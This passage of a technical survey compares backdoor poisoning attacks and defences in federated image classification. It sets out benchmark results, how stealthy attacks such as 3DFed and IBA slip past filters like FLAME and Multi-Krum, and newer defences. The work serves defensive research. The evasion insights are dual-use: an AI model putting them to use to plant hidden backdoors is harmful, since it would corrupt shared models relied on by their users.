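Wan and colleagues directly measured the trade-off for filters that reject whole updates. Their filter uses each model's weights to score how strongly its neurons could react to a trigger, then sorts the models into two groups by score. If the groups differ by more than a threshold, it rejects the higher-scoring group, so a lower threshold is stricter. They tested ten thresholds on CIFAR-10, and the table shows six of them.

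| Threshold | Poisoned updates rejected, 3DFed attack | Honest updates rejected, 3DFed attack | Honest updates rejected, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 42.7% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0% | 8.2% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 18.2% | 0% | 0% |

At strict thresholds, the filter rejects honest updates only in rounds without an attack. A defender who tuned the threshold only on attacked rounds would see perfect results at 0.01, then lose 43% of honest updates when no one was attacking.

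With a threshold between 0.03 and 1, the filter accepted no poisoned models and rejected no honest ones. The safe range is this wide because the score separated the two groups in this test. A threshold on length, distance or angle has no such range against camouflaged updates. Even for this filter, the range comes from one attack on one dataset, and a server can't run the experiment on its own clients without knowing which are malicious.

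Abacha and colleagues try to reduce the trade-off by readmitting some rejected clients. Their server compares each rejected client's update with the direction of the average over many rounds and takes back those that pass. At the strictest setting they tried, the defence rejected 24.7% of honest clients on CIFAR-10. A looser setting rejected 3.7% and still caught 99.8% of the poisoned updates, but at the loosest setting the defence began to miss attackers.

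Readmitting suspected clients added 1.56 percentage points of accuracy, more than any other part of the defence. The study tuned this setting with 20% of clients malicious. The backdoor's success rate stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients malicious, then rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%.

### Which clients lose most

A central server sends the same model to everyone, so the people whose images resemble the rejected ones lose accuracy. In the deer example, client 20's accuracy on its own photographs drops from 85% to zero, while the other 19 clients lose nothing. The results above are all single accuracy figures for a balanced test set, which don't show this difference between clients.

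*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) studies decentralised federated learning, which has no server. Each client receives models from its neighbours, combines them with one of the usual rules, and averages the result equally with its own model, so clients end up with different models. In the main tests, 20 clients had ten neighbours each, and 15% of the clients were malicious. The table shows the accuracy of the worst honest client's model on CIFAR-10, averaged over Neurotoxin and two attacks with optimised triggers, A3FL and IBA.

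| Rule | IID | Alpha 0.5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 84.7% | 79.1% | 5.6 |
| Norm clipping | 84.7% | 78.5% | 6.2 |
| FLAME | 84.4% | 76.6% | 7.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.6% | 72.9% | 10.7 |

When clients have similar data, the rules' accuracies are within about a point of one another. At an alpha of 0.5, the worst client's accuracy is 6 points lower under Multi-Krum than under the trimmed mean. FLAME and Multi-Krum, which discard whole updates, lower the worst client's accuracy more than the two rules that use part of every update. Bouchiha and colleagues don't identify the worst client, so it's unclear whether its data is unusual. The loss could also be larger with a central server, where clients can't fall back on their own models.

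Severe filtering can lower accuracy and still fail to stop the backdoor. UBAR, a decentralised rule that filters neighbours' models by distance and then by their loss on the client's own images, left the worst client with 72.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the A3FL attack at an alpha of 0.5, and the backdoor still worked on up to 81.9% of triggered images. With the trimmed mean, the worst client had 79.2% accuracy and the backdoor worked on at most 41.7% of triggered images. On traffic signs with the same alpha, the worst client's accuracy averaged 81.7% under UBAR and 94.0% under the trimmed mean.

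## What the image benchmarks show and why they disagree

Dao and colleagues tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, an alpha of 0.5 and a plain patch as the trigger, and the backdoor worked on 84.2% of triggered images. It worked on only 1.9% when Abacha and colleagues tested FLAME with the same dataset, network, alpha and kind of trigger. Results for Krum and the trimmed mean conflict in similar ways. Most of these conflicts probably come from differences in experimental set-up, particularly in which clients take part in each round and what the server knows about them.

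### One benchmark, five rules

Dao and colleagues built their benchmark to run published attacks and defences under the same conditions. For CIFAR-10, they split the training images among 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random each round. It trained the model for 2,000 rounds with FedAvg and no attackers, then for 300 more with the defence being tested, so that the model could adapt to the defence before the attack started. The attack lasted 300 rounds, and the table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over the last 30. A3FL and IBA are attacks with optimised triggers. The last column comes from a separate test in which the attackers sent enlarged updates once.

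| Rule | Fixed patch | Edge cases | A3FL | IBA | Single shot, fixed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 57.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% | 75.8% |
| Multi-Krum, with the true $f$ | 12.2% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% | not reported |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% | not reported |

Against the fixed patch, FLAME did worse than random rejection would have. With ten clients, it must keep at least six, so it rejects up to four. Attacked rounds contain about 1.5 attackers on average. Rejecting four clients at random would catch 40% of the poisoned updates, and about 15% of the rejections would be correct. FLAME caught 11.5%, and 4.1% of its rejections were correct. These figures imply that it rejected about four clients per attacked round and that poisoned updates made up about 23% of the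 updates it kept, compared with 15% before filtering.

Multi-Krum caught 83% of the poisoned updates in the same test. Update length may explain the difference from FLAME. A converged model has little left to learn from ordinary images but a lot to learn from triggered ones, so a poisoned update is probably longer than most honest ones unless the attacker limits its length, and these attackers didn't. Krum's distances grow with an update's length, but if this version of FLAME compared the angles between updates, it would have ignored length when choosing which clients to reject.

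Trimming may not explain the whole gap between the trimmed mean and FedAvg. Under the trimmed mean, the ASR peaked at 94.6% and stayed above 50% for only 20 rounds after the attack ended, while under FedAvg it peaked at 70.5% and stayed above 50% for 263 rounds. A higher server learning rate also produces a higher peak and a faster decline, and Dao and colleagues set this rate to 0.1 for every defence that has one. If FedAvg applied a tenth of each averaged update and the trimmed mean applied all of its result, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trimming.

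Their results on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The backdoor lasted about as long under FedAvg (48 rounds) as under the trimmed mean (49 rounds), but its attack success rate was higher with the trimmed mean (85.6% against 65.2%).

IBA's success rate was 100% under all five rules, although Multi-Krum rejected 81.8% of its poisoned updates. Optimised triggers can work on up to 60% of images before any poisoning, so a filter has limited influence on the success rate. The table doesn't show how much of the remaining 40 points came from the updates that Multi-Krum missed. A run in which the malicious clients used an optimised trigger but sent only honest updates would settle this. The benchmark also includes Robust Learning Rate, which reverses the change to any weight when too few clients agree on its direction. It was the only aggregation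 rule to hold IBA below 100%, at 60.8%, but a model trained under it without attackers reached only 27.9% accuracy.

Krum's 75.8% in the single-shot test is surprising for a rule designed to ignore outliers. Dao and colleagues explain that the enlarged updates are far from the honest ones but close to one another. That alone shouldn't be enough for Krum to select one, because it selects the update with the lowest score. If a round has no more than the $f$ malicious clients the server assumes, each malicious update has some distant honest updates among its neighbours, which gives it a very high score. Krum can select an update from a distant group only if the group has more than $f$ members, so the server probably assumed too few attackers in that round. On handwritten characters, Krum held the same attack to 0.6%.

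The ranking of the filters also reverses on FEMNIST, which has 3,550 clients, each holding one person's handwriting. The server picks 30 of them per round. Against the fixed patch, FLAME caught 69.4% of the poisoned updates and Multi-Krum 26.3%. Against IBA, FLAME caught 1.3% and Multi-Krum 0.2%. Rejecting the same number of updates at random would have caught about 10% for Multi-Krum and more for FLAME, so the poisoned updates must have looked more ordinary to the filters than the honest ones. One likely reason is that an optimised trigger needs only a small change to the model.

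### Three attacks that meet FLAME and Multi-Krum

Wan and colleagues compared defences on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also used 100 clients, but 20 were malicious, and the server picked 20 clients per round, always including four attackers. The data were somewhat less uneven, with an alpha of 0.9. Their ASR includes images of the target class, so a model without a backdoor scores about 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

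| Dataset | Rule | Model replacement | CerP | 3DFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FedAvg | 99.7% | 88.3% | 77.2% |
| | Multi-Krum | 9.7% | 9.8% | 85.1% |
| | FLAME | 9.6% | 9.7% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 99.7% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| | Multi-Krum | 9.7% | 10.0% | 97.3% |
| | FLAME | 8.7% | 10.6% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | FedAvg | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Multi-Krum | 1.0% | 1.1% | 100% |
| | FLAME | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

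Both filters either removed the backdoor completely or did nothing useful against it. Each filter also rejected either all the poisoned updates or almost none, whereas Dao and colleagues measured many rejection rates in between. With four attackers in every round, the conditions are nearly the same each time, so a filter that fails once will probably keep failing. With random selection, the number of attackers varies from none to several, and a filter that can handle one may not handle three.

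On MNIST, 3DFed succeeded more often against the filters than against plain averaging (FedAvg). Poisoned updates made up 20% of the average under FedAvg. Multi-Krum rejected four honest clients and no attackers, which raised that share to 25%, and FLAME rejected nine honest clients, which raised it to 36%. The attack success rate rose with the share, from 77.2% under FedAvg to 85.1% under Multi-Krum and 91.4% under FLAME. On CIFAR-10, the success rate had almost no room to rise above its FedAvg level.

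CerP is designed to keep its updates close to honest ones, yet both filters caught it on all three datasets. A paper that calls its attack stealthy may have tested it against weaker filters, or with a different network or mix of data. FLAME's success against 3DFed on CIFAR-100 may be partly due to chance. Wan and colleagues fixed the random seed so that others could reproduce their results, but a fixed seed also repeats a lucky or unlucky run.

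### Results from 2026

In August 2026, Bouchiha and colleagues tested thirteen defences in their network without a central server, where each of 20 clients filters the models of ten neighbours. Three of the clients are malicious and attack from round 30 to round 60. The table gives the highest ASR among the honest clients. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign photographs.

| Attack | Rule | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, alpha 0.5 | GTSRB, IID | GTSRB, alpha 0.5 |
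|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | Multi-Krum | 12.8% | 20.5% | 6.0% | 77.3% |
| | Trimmed mean | 13.8% | 26.1% | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| | FLAME | 14.8% | 23.9% | 10.6% | 6.4% |
| A3FL | Multi-Krum | 37.0% | 77.6% | 4.9% | 85.1% |
| | Trimmed mean | 25.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 39.0% |
| | FLAME | 40.0% | 43.6% | 4.7% | 36.4% |
| IBA | Multi-Krum | 77.5% | 79.3% | 4.6% | 84.1% |
| | Trimmed mean | 81.0% | 87.0% | 66.7% | 66.4% |
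| | FLAME | 87.4% | 88.2% | 10.0% | 67.9% |

IBA again beat all thirteen defences on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of at least 67.7% against each. Many of the same defences stopped IBA on traffic signs when clients had similar data, so Bouchiha and colleagues attribute its success on CIFAR-10 to the dataset rather than the filters. Multi-Krum was the most sensitive to how data was split among clients. On traffic signs, it held all three attacks to an ASR of 6% or less with IID data but let all three reach at least 77% at an alpha of 0.5. The trimmed mean's results hardly changed between these two settings because it didn't work very well against the optimised triggers in either.

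These numbers differ from a central server's in several ways. A client with ten random neighbours has 1.6 malicious ones on average, but about one honest client in eight has all three malicious clients as neighbours, and the worst-hit client is probably one of those. For that client, 30% of the incoming models are poisoned, but its own model makes up half of the result, so the poisoned models' direct share is 15%. The attack also lasts only 30 rounds, a tenth as long as in Dao and colleagues' test, which may be why A3FL reached 41.7% against the trimmed mean here and 100% there. The table has no row for plain averaging, so it doesn't show how much each filter helped.

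Bouchiha and colleagues ran one attack both with and without a server, but on smartphone motion data. With a server, Multi-Krum and FLAME held the ASR to roughly 16% to 21%. Both defenses did worse without a server, especially in larger networks, because each client sees only a few models and its own model gradually absorbs the backdoor. If the same holds for images, the table makes the filters look weaker than they would be on a server.

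FLAME did much better in a May 2026 test by Abacha and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at an alpha of 0.5, it caught at least 99.8% of poisoned updates, and the ASR was 1.9% for a fixed patch, 2.1% for a trigger split between clients and 1.3% for Neurotoxin. Under FedAvg, the same attacks reached 99.8%, 46.4% and 99.5%.

### Which clients take part, and when

| Study | Clients | Malicious | Clients in a round | Malicious clients in a round |
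|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dao and colleagues | 100 | 10 | 10, at random | 1 on average |
| Wan and colleagues | 100 | 20 | 20 | always 4 |
| Abacha and colleagues | 20 | 4 | all 20 | always 4 |
| Bouchiha and colleagues | 20 | 3 | all 20, ten neighbours each | up to 3 among a client's neighbours |

Lian and colleagues argue that a server's exposure depends on the malicious updates it receives, regardless of the share of clients the attacker controls. Most of the nineteen attack studies they reviewed report only that share. Twelve of the nineteen also don't report what happened to the backdoor once the attackers stopped, so nobody can compare how long those backdoors lasted.

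Changing only the schedule of when attackers take part can reverse a conclusion. In the original paper on split triggers, all the attackers took part in every round of the multi-shot test, and splitting the trigger made the attack stronger. Dao and colleagues instead picked clients at random, and under FedAvg the split trigger reached 37.8%, against 58.2% for a complete trigger. When they restored the original schedule, the split trigger became more effective and lasted longer.

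The model's starting point is probably one reason FLAME did so well in Abacha and colleagues' experiments. They train for 100 rounds in total, while Dao and colleagues attack a model that has already converged. Early in training, honest clients agree on much of what the model still has to learn, so their updates have a lot in common and a poisoned update that differs from them stands out. After convergence, honest updates have little in common and mostly reflect the differences between clients' data, so a camouflaged update can blend in more easily.

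Another reason may be that the malicious clients in Abacha and colleagues' test trained for more passes over their data than the honest clients. More training usually makes an update longer and pulls it further towards the client's own data, and both effects make it easier to detect. An attacker trying to avoid detection would have no reason to train this way. But the two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. Lian and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on split triggers by changing one factor at a time in 875 paired runs, but no one has yet done the same for these filters.

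### What the server and the attackers know

Researchers set Multi-Krum's $f$ in different ways, and Dao and colleagues set it to the exact number of malicious clients in each round. Multi-Krum then rejects as many updates as there are attackers, so for each attacker it misses, it rejects one honest client's update. This is why the share of poisoned updates it caught always equals the share of its rejections that were correct. No real server knows how many attackers a round contains, so the 12.2% against the fixed patch is a best case.

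Wan and colleagues also use the true number of malicious clients, but that number is four in every round, so a server with a good estimate could match it. Subramanian and colleagues set $f$ to the number of malicious clients in the whole run and average only the five updates with the best scores, whereas Wan and colleagues average 16 in a round with 20 clients. Although the two rules share a name, averaging only five updates discards far more honest ones and gives a poisoned update that gets through more than three times as much weight.

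Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, call a defender "informed" if it knows something about the attack, such as the number of attackers. They point out that even defences that don't require such information often rely on hidden assumptions. For example, a rule that checks the length of updates works only if attackers change the length. Every existing defence they tested failed against at least one attack, although they focused mainly on attacks that lower accuracy.

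Experiments also differ in the data they give malicious clients. Several earlier papers gave them all the same dataset, while Dao and colleagues gave each a different one. They found that this choice greatly affects the success of Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed to plant lasting backdoors. When attackers have different data, their updates point in different directions, which makes it easier for honest training to erase the backdoor.

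Whether attackers share the same data should matter for filters too. Attackers with the same data send similar updates, which lower one another's Krum scores, but FoolsGold catches similar updates more easily. The same attack could therefore look stronger against Krum and weaker against FoolsGold in a paper that uses shared data.

### Errors in code and in papers

Dao and colleagues checked the published code of earlier attacks and found that most of it adds the trigger to an image after the software rescales the pixel values for the network. In a deployed system, the trigger has to be in the picture before that step, so nobody could carry out these attacks in quite the same form. The Neurotoxin code used the same triggered images for training and testing, so its results partly measure whether the model remembers those images. It also measured how often images of one class receive the label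 of another, while most papers count triggered images from every class. Its ASR therefore isn't comparable with the others.

Correct code can still differ from what a method's inventors intended. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark may contain mistakes, and they mention FLAME in particular because its clustering step is sensitive to its settings. A result worse than random rejection is a reason to suspect a bug, but the same code caught 69.4% of the poisoned updates on handwritten characters, so it doesn't simply keep the updates it should reject.

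Some papers also contain inconsistent results. *FAROS* reports that Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging against constrain-and-scale on CIFAR-10, but it gives Multi-Krum's ASR as 26.8% in the table and 46.8% in the text. Both numbers are above FedAvg's 13.9%, so Multi-Krum did worse either way. Dao and colleagues write that Multi-Krum held the edge-case attack below 20%, but their table gives 35.4%. They also write that detection fell to nearly random levels for every filter against optimised triggers, but the table shows that Multi-Krum caught more than 80% of those updates on CIFAR-10. In both cases, the table is probably more reliable because it gives the full results.

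### Researchers who test their own defence

Wan and colleagues, Abacha and colleagues, and *FAROS* each propose a defence, and in each paper the new defence performs best overall. Researchers know their own method well and can tune it carefully, but they usually run competing methods with published settings that may not suit the new experiment. They also choose the attacks, and a new defence usually starts from a weakness they noticed in older ones.

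Tests of Xu and colleagues' filter, which uses directions and signs, show how large the effect can be. The complete defence held the ASR to 1.7% in their own CIFAR-10 test, but Abacha and colleagues measured 87.8% under what look like the same conditions. At least one of these results must depend on details that descriptions of experiments usually leave out, such as the number of training passes or the length of the run.

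Results that go against the researchers' interest are more convincing. Wan and colleagues had nothing to gain from showing that Multi-Krum and FLAME stop CerP everywhere, or that FLAME stops 3DFed on CIFAR-100. Dao and colleagues don't propose a defence, so they have less reason to favour any of the rules. Bouchiha and colleagues have some stake in the outcome, since one of the thirteen defences they compare is their own modification of an earlier rule.

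### Whether the attackers are too numerous

The image tests in the table above give the attacker 10% to 20% of clients, at least a hundred times the 0.01% to 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for very large systems. Yue and colleagues add that many published attacks rely on detailed knowledge of honest clients' updates or the server's aggregation rule, which is why some researchers think the danger is overstated.

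The share of malicious clients affects what a benchmark result means. In Dao and colleagues' set-up, the server receives about 300 poisoned updates during the attack. If 0.1% of the clients were malicious, it would receive about three. In the earlier example with four attackers among 20 clients, 100 rounds of plain averaging moved the model by 6.0 honest deviations in the backdoor's direction. At 0.1%, the same movement would take 20,000 rounds, even if honest training never reversed any of it. A camouflaged attack depends on repetition, so a low rate weakens it more than it weakens an attack that uses one enormous update.

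The weakest of the three replies to this argument is that a tiny share of attackers has already been enough. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only 0.01% of the participants to backdoor a word-prediction model, but they used enlarged updates, which clipping shortens. Their result shows that a large system needs a limit on the length of updates, not that camouflaged updates work with the same share of attackers.

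A better reply is that the estimate covers only one kind of system. If 20 hospitals train a model together, a single malicious one is 5% of the clients, and it takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues expect contracts and professional maintenance to prevent tampering in such groups. A contract deters the hospital but does little to stop an intruder who has taken over its computers. Lian and colleagues also list colluding organisations, fleets of hijacked devices and fake identities among realistic threats. Fake identities matter for large systems too, because an attacker who can easily register new clients doesn't need to break into millions of real phones.

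The third reply is that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks meant to lower accuracy, not backdoors. Such an attack has to overcome the honest clients on images they all hold, whereas a backdoor changes the model's behaviour on images that honest clients rarely or never see. But this only means that their evidence doesn't settle the question. Chen and colleagues found that several backdoor attacks also lost their effect under practical conditions.

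The argument is therefore strong for a system with millions of verified phones but weak for a small group of organisations, which is closer to what most image benchmarks simulate. For the phones, it also weakens the case for filters that reject whole updates. If the server picks ten clients per round and 0.1% of clients are malicious, about one round in a hundred contains a poisoned update. FLAME rejected 39.3% of honest updates in Dao and colleagues' rounds without attackers. At that rate, it would discard the updates of nearly four honest clients in each of the other 99 rounds.

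## Defences that look for other evidence or combine two kinds

Wan and colleagues attribute the failure of older filters to the statistics they use, which describe how an update compares with other updates and not how the model classifies triggered images. If they are right, a filter that measures something closer to the backdoor itself should do better. Several recent defences test this idea, and most of them stop attacks that FLAME and Multi-Krum miss, though not always for the reason Wan and colleagues give.

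### MARS scores neurons by how strongly they could react

Wan and colleagues built their own defence, MARS, on the idea that a backdoor works through a few neurons that react strongly to the trigger. Ideally, the server would measure how much each neuron's output changes when someone adds the trigger to an image. It has neither the images nor the trigger, so Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit instead. Write $x$ for an image, $x'$ for the same image with the trigger, and $F_k^{(l)}$ for the output of neuron $k$ in layer $l$. Then

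$$\mathbb{E}\,\|F_k^{(l)}(x)-F_k^{(l)}(x')\| \;\le\; C_k^{(l)}\cdot\prod_{i<l} C^{(i)}\cdot \mathbb{E}\,\|x-x'\| .$$

Here $C_k^{(l)}$ is the neuron's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For example, a neuron that multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results has a constant of 5, the length of the vector (3, 4). The other factors, the constants of the earlier layers and the size of the trigger, are the same for every neuron in a layer, so Wan and colleagues drop them and use $C_k^{(l)}$ as the neuron's score. The server can compute it from the weights alone.

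In each round, the server does the following:

1. It scores every neuron in each client's model, skipping the fully connected layers to save time.
2. It keeps the highest 5% of scores in each layer and joins them into one list per client.
3. It sorts the clients into two groups with K-means, a standard clustering method, using the Wasserstein distance between their lists.
4. If the centres of the two groups are less than 0.03 apart, it accepts everyone. Otherwise it rejects the group with the higher scores.

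The Wasserstein distance ignores the order of the values. For two lists of equal length, it is the average absolute difference between matching positions after sorting both. Comparing the values in their original order would be misleading because the same backdoor can occupy different neurons in different clients' models. Wan and colleagues illustrate this with two lists from backdoored models, A = (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and B = (5, 5, 3, 2, 2), and one from an honest model, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

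| Distance | A to B | A to honest | B to honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 6.16 | 5.48 | 6.16 |
| Cosine | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Wasserstein | 0.40 | 2.00 | 2.40 |

Only the Wasserstein distance puts the two backdoored models closest together. Against CerP on CIFAR-10, MARS caught every poisoned update with the Wasserstein distance, but only 35.0% with the Euclidean distance and 32.5% with the cosine distance. With either of those two, it also rejected more than half of the honest updates.

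MARS kept the attack success rate (ASR) at chance level against model replacement, CerP and 3DFed on all three of Wan and colleagues' main datasets. On CIFAR-10, it also detected 99.2% of the updates from A3FL and 98.9% of those from Chameleon. Step 4 doesn't rely on an honest majority, and MARS still detected every attacker when 19 of the 20 clients in a round were malicious. The test on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, is less informative because it covered only model replacement. Wan and colleagues couldn't get the two stealthier attacks, CerP and 3DFed, to work there.

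The formula justifies the score less well than the results might suggest. A neuron with a high constant could react strongly to some change in its input, but that change need not be the trigger. The dropped factors are also the same only for neurons within one model, but the server compares scores between models. This may do little harm, because all the models in a round start from the same weights.

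The score also isn't specific to backdoors. In Wan and colleagues' tests, MARS caught every poisoned update from "Little Is Enough", an attack that only lowers accuracy, while Multi-Krum caught none. This is useful for a defender, but it suggests that MARS is partly an outlier detector with a better statistic.

### Attackers who lower their scores

Wan and colleagues also tested attackers who know about MARS and try to keep their neurons' scores low. When the attackers did this mildly, the server still caught all of them. When they did it strongly, their scores fell below those of the honest clients. The server then rejected at least 97.5% of the honest updates and accepted every poisoned one.

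The resulting model had an accuracy of 10.0% and an ASR of 100%, so it must have given the attacker's label to every image. Nobody would deploy such a model, so the attack failed as a backdoor. But the filter also failed completely, because it assumed that the group with the higher scores was malicious.

Wan and colleagues fixed this by having the server keep the larger group instead of the one with lower scores. This rejected every poisoned update and no honest ones at all five strengths they tried, because the two groups still had clearly different scores. But it again requires an honest majority, so it can't handle the round with 19 malicious clients. The server's operator has to decide in advance whether to prioritize defending against attackers who know the server's rule or attackers who outnumber the honest clients.

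In all of these tests, the poisoned models scored either clearly higher or clearly lower than the honest ones. Wan and colleagues report no test in which the scores matched. If they did match, the two groups would be less than 0.03 apart and the server would accept every model. Fenaux and colleagues argue that a well-informed attacker could match the scores, and they designed an attack to do so but left running it to future work. It is therefore an open question whether a model can match honest scores and keep a working backdoor.

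### Planted test tasks, layers and client histories

BackdoorIndicator, which Songze Li and Yanbo Dai introduced in 2024, tests behaviour more directly. The server first teaches the shared model an extra task using images unlike the clients' data, such as traffic signs when the clients are training on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gradually erases what the model learned from these images, but planting a backdoor slows the erasure. The server therefore rejects any returned model that still performs the extra task too well. It doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or target label.

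Wan and colleagues compared BackdoorIndicator with MARS on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results with traffic signs as the planted task.

| Attack | Poisoned updates caught | Honest updates rejected | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 97.5% | 0% | 9.3% |
| CerP | 37.5% | 0.6% | 71.9% |
| 3DFed | 0% | 53.8% | 96.7% |

These results count against the simple version of Wan and colleagues' explanation. BackdoorIndicator did far worse than MARS, even though it measures how a model behaves and MARS measures only the model's weights. Wan and colleagues suggest that BackdoorIndicator's designers checked their idea only on attackers who train without trying to hide. A competitor ran this test and may have used settings that didn't suit BackdoorIndicator, but that is unlikely to explain a detection rate of zero.

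FedMAST, which Subramanian and colleagues published in September 2026, mostly uses familiar measurements but many more of them. The server computes 22 features of each update, including lengths, angles and singular values, some for the whole update and some for particular layers. From these it derives three scores: how unusual the update is within the round, how it compares with previously accepted updates, and whether the usual relationships between features still hold. An update that stays close to past ones overall but changes one late layer a lot would score high on the third. The server rejects an update when at least two of the three scores are too high. It can also reject an update if the client's singular values drift slowly over time.

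In Subramanian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, with 100 clients and ten per round, FedMAST kept the attack success rate between 0.9% and 2.6% for six attacks. Under FLAME, 3DFed reached 85.3%, and an attack that matches honest directions layer by layer reached 94.7%. An attack designed to reduce the evidence FedMAST uses reached 1.0% under FedMAST and 26.2% under FLAME. The network had only 0.27 million weights, which gave an attacker far fewer places to hide a change than a ResNet-18 would.

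FedMAST's success fits the idea that stealthy updates are hidden only from coarse measurements of a whole update. FedMAST needs some of its finer scores to work well. Without the drift score, it caught only 29.6% of the updates from the layer-by-layer attack, down from 99.7%, and the ASR rose to 24.1%.

The drift score works only for clients that the server can recognise and has seen at least five times. These conditions are easy to meet with 20 hospitals but hard with millions of phones, most of which rarely take part. An attacker could also return under a new identity, a case Subramanian and colleagues haven't tested.

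FedMAST rejected between 4.2% and 23.8% of honest updates, and the rejections fell mostly on the same few clients. Under the layer-by-layer attack, the server rejected 83% of the updates from five honest clients and 19% of everyone else's. Those five clients had an ordinary mix of labels, so a server couldn't have identified them in advance from the unevenness of their data.

In Abacha and colleagues' FedSurrogate, from May 2026, the server finds the five layers where the clients' updates disagree most in direction. It clusters the clients on those layers alone, using the same clustering method as FLAME. After readmitting some rejected clients, the server repairs the remaining suspicious models instead of discarding them. It replaces their five critical layers with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the result 30% of the normal weight in the average. The other layers stay,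 so the global model still learns something from that client's images.

On CIFAR-10 at an alpha of 0.5, FedSurrogate kept the ASR of three attacks at about 2% or less, with 87.7% accuracy against 83.3% for FLAME. Since FLAME also stopped these attacks, the comparison shows only that FedSurrogate preserves more accuracy. Abacha and colleagues also tested harder attacks, including two from attackers who knew the defence, and the ASR never exceeded 2.6%. But they report these results only for FedSurrogate, so it is hard to say how difficult the attacks were.

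The paper's explanation of the readmission step also contradicts its algorithm. According to the text, honest clients have high alignment scores, but the published algorithm readmits clients with low ones. The good results suggest that the algorithm is right and the explanation wrong, but anyone reusing the method should check the code.

### Filtering and then fine-tuning

A small enough shift gets past any filter, so *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux et al., first released September 2025 and since revised) adds a second defence to remove any backdoor that gets through.

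Their theory uses the distance $D$ between the average honest update and the average malicious one. Filters and robust aggregation rules, which they call the anvil, stop attacks with $D$ above some value $D_1$. The hammer is fine-tuning, in which the server trains the shared model further on a small set of clean images. This pulls the weights towards those of a model trained only on clean data. It can undo a small change, but undoing a large one would take so much training that the model would forget what it learned from the clients. Fine-tuning therefore removes backdoors with $D$ below some value $D_2$.

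An attack gets past a filter if $D$ is below $D_1$ and survives fine-tuning if $D$ is above $D_2$, so an attacker who faces both defences succeeds only if $D$ lies between $D_2$ and $D_1$. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that for some pairs of defences $D_2$ is at least as large as $D_1$, in which case no attack would succeed against both. The theory also explains why combining two filters may not help, since both may act against large deviations, as FLAME's filter and clipping do.

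To test the theory, Fenaux and colleagues used their worst-case attacker, who sees all the honest updates and knows the server's rule. They designed attacks on 13 defences but ran only seven of those attacks. In the CIFAR-10 tests, they used 20 clients and counted a defence as broken when the ASR exceeded 50%. The table lists the smallest number of malicious clients that broke each defence. Multi-Metrics is a filter that scores updates using two kinds of distance and the cosine, then keeps the best-scoring 30%.

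| Defence | Clients needed, alone | ASR, alone | Clients needed, with fine-tuning | ASR, with fine-tuning | Accuracy, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

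Fine-tuning alone failed against one malicious client, with an ASR of 87.5%. Combining it with FLAME or Krum gave a large improvement, since neither part of the combination withstood more than one or two attackers on its own. The pattern also held when clients' data differed (alpha = 0.5). With fine-tuning added, eight attackers reached an ASR of 12.6% against FLAME and 19.9% against Krum.

A defence that is "not broken" can still leave a backdoor in the model. When Fenaux and colleagues ran four ordinary attacks against the FLAME combination, the ASR was between 3% and 4%, so the ASR evidently excludes images of the target class. The remaining 13.7% and 26.9% are therefore real effects of the backdoor. A trigger that works on one image in four may be enough for an attacker who, for example, wants to get a forged picture past an automatic check and has unlimited attempts.

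The combinations also lower accuracy. With eight attackers, the model reached 84.6% with no defence, about nine points more than with Krum plus fine-tuning and ten more than with FLAME plus fine-tuning. With non-IID data, accuracy with FLAME plus fine-tuning fell to 70.1%.

The results for clipping and median-of-means don't fit the theory as stated, in which every robust aggregation rule removes all backdoors above some $D_1$. The attack that broke median-of-means used updates much longer than honest ones. Clipping and median-of-means limit how far a large update can move the model, but they don't remove its effect. For these rules, the shift that remains after aggregation would be a better quantity to study than $D$. That remaining shift may also be why fine-tuning rescued only the three defences that can reject whole updates.

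Fenaux and colleagues also tested each combination only against the attack they had designed for its filter alone. They argue that fine-tuning does not change the attacker's best choice, which is the largest $D$ that still passes the filter. That would be true if only the size of the change determined whether fine-tuning can remove it. But fine-tuning on clean images barely reverses changes along flat directions of the loss, so one backdoor may survive much better than another of the same size. An attacker who took the fine-tuning into account might do better than these results suggest.

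### Clean images at the server

Fenaux and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and using more images brought only marginal gains. The server can decide when to stop without knowing the trigger, because in every test the stage of fine-tuning with the highest ordinary accuracy also kept the ASR below 50%.

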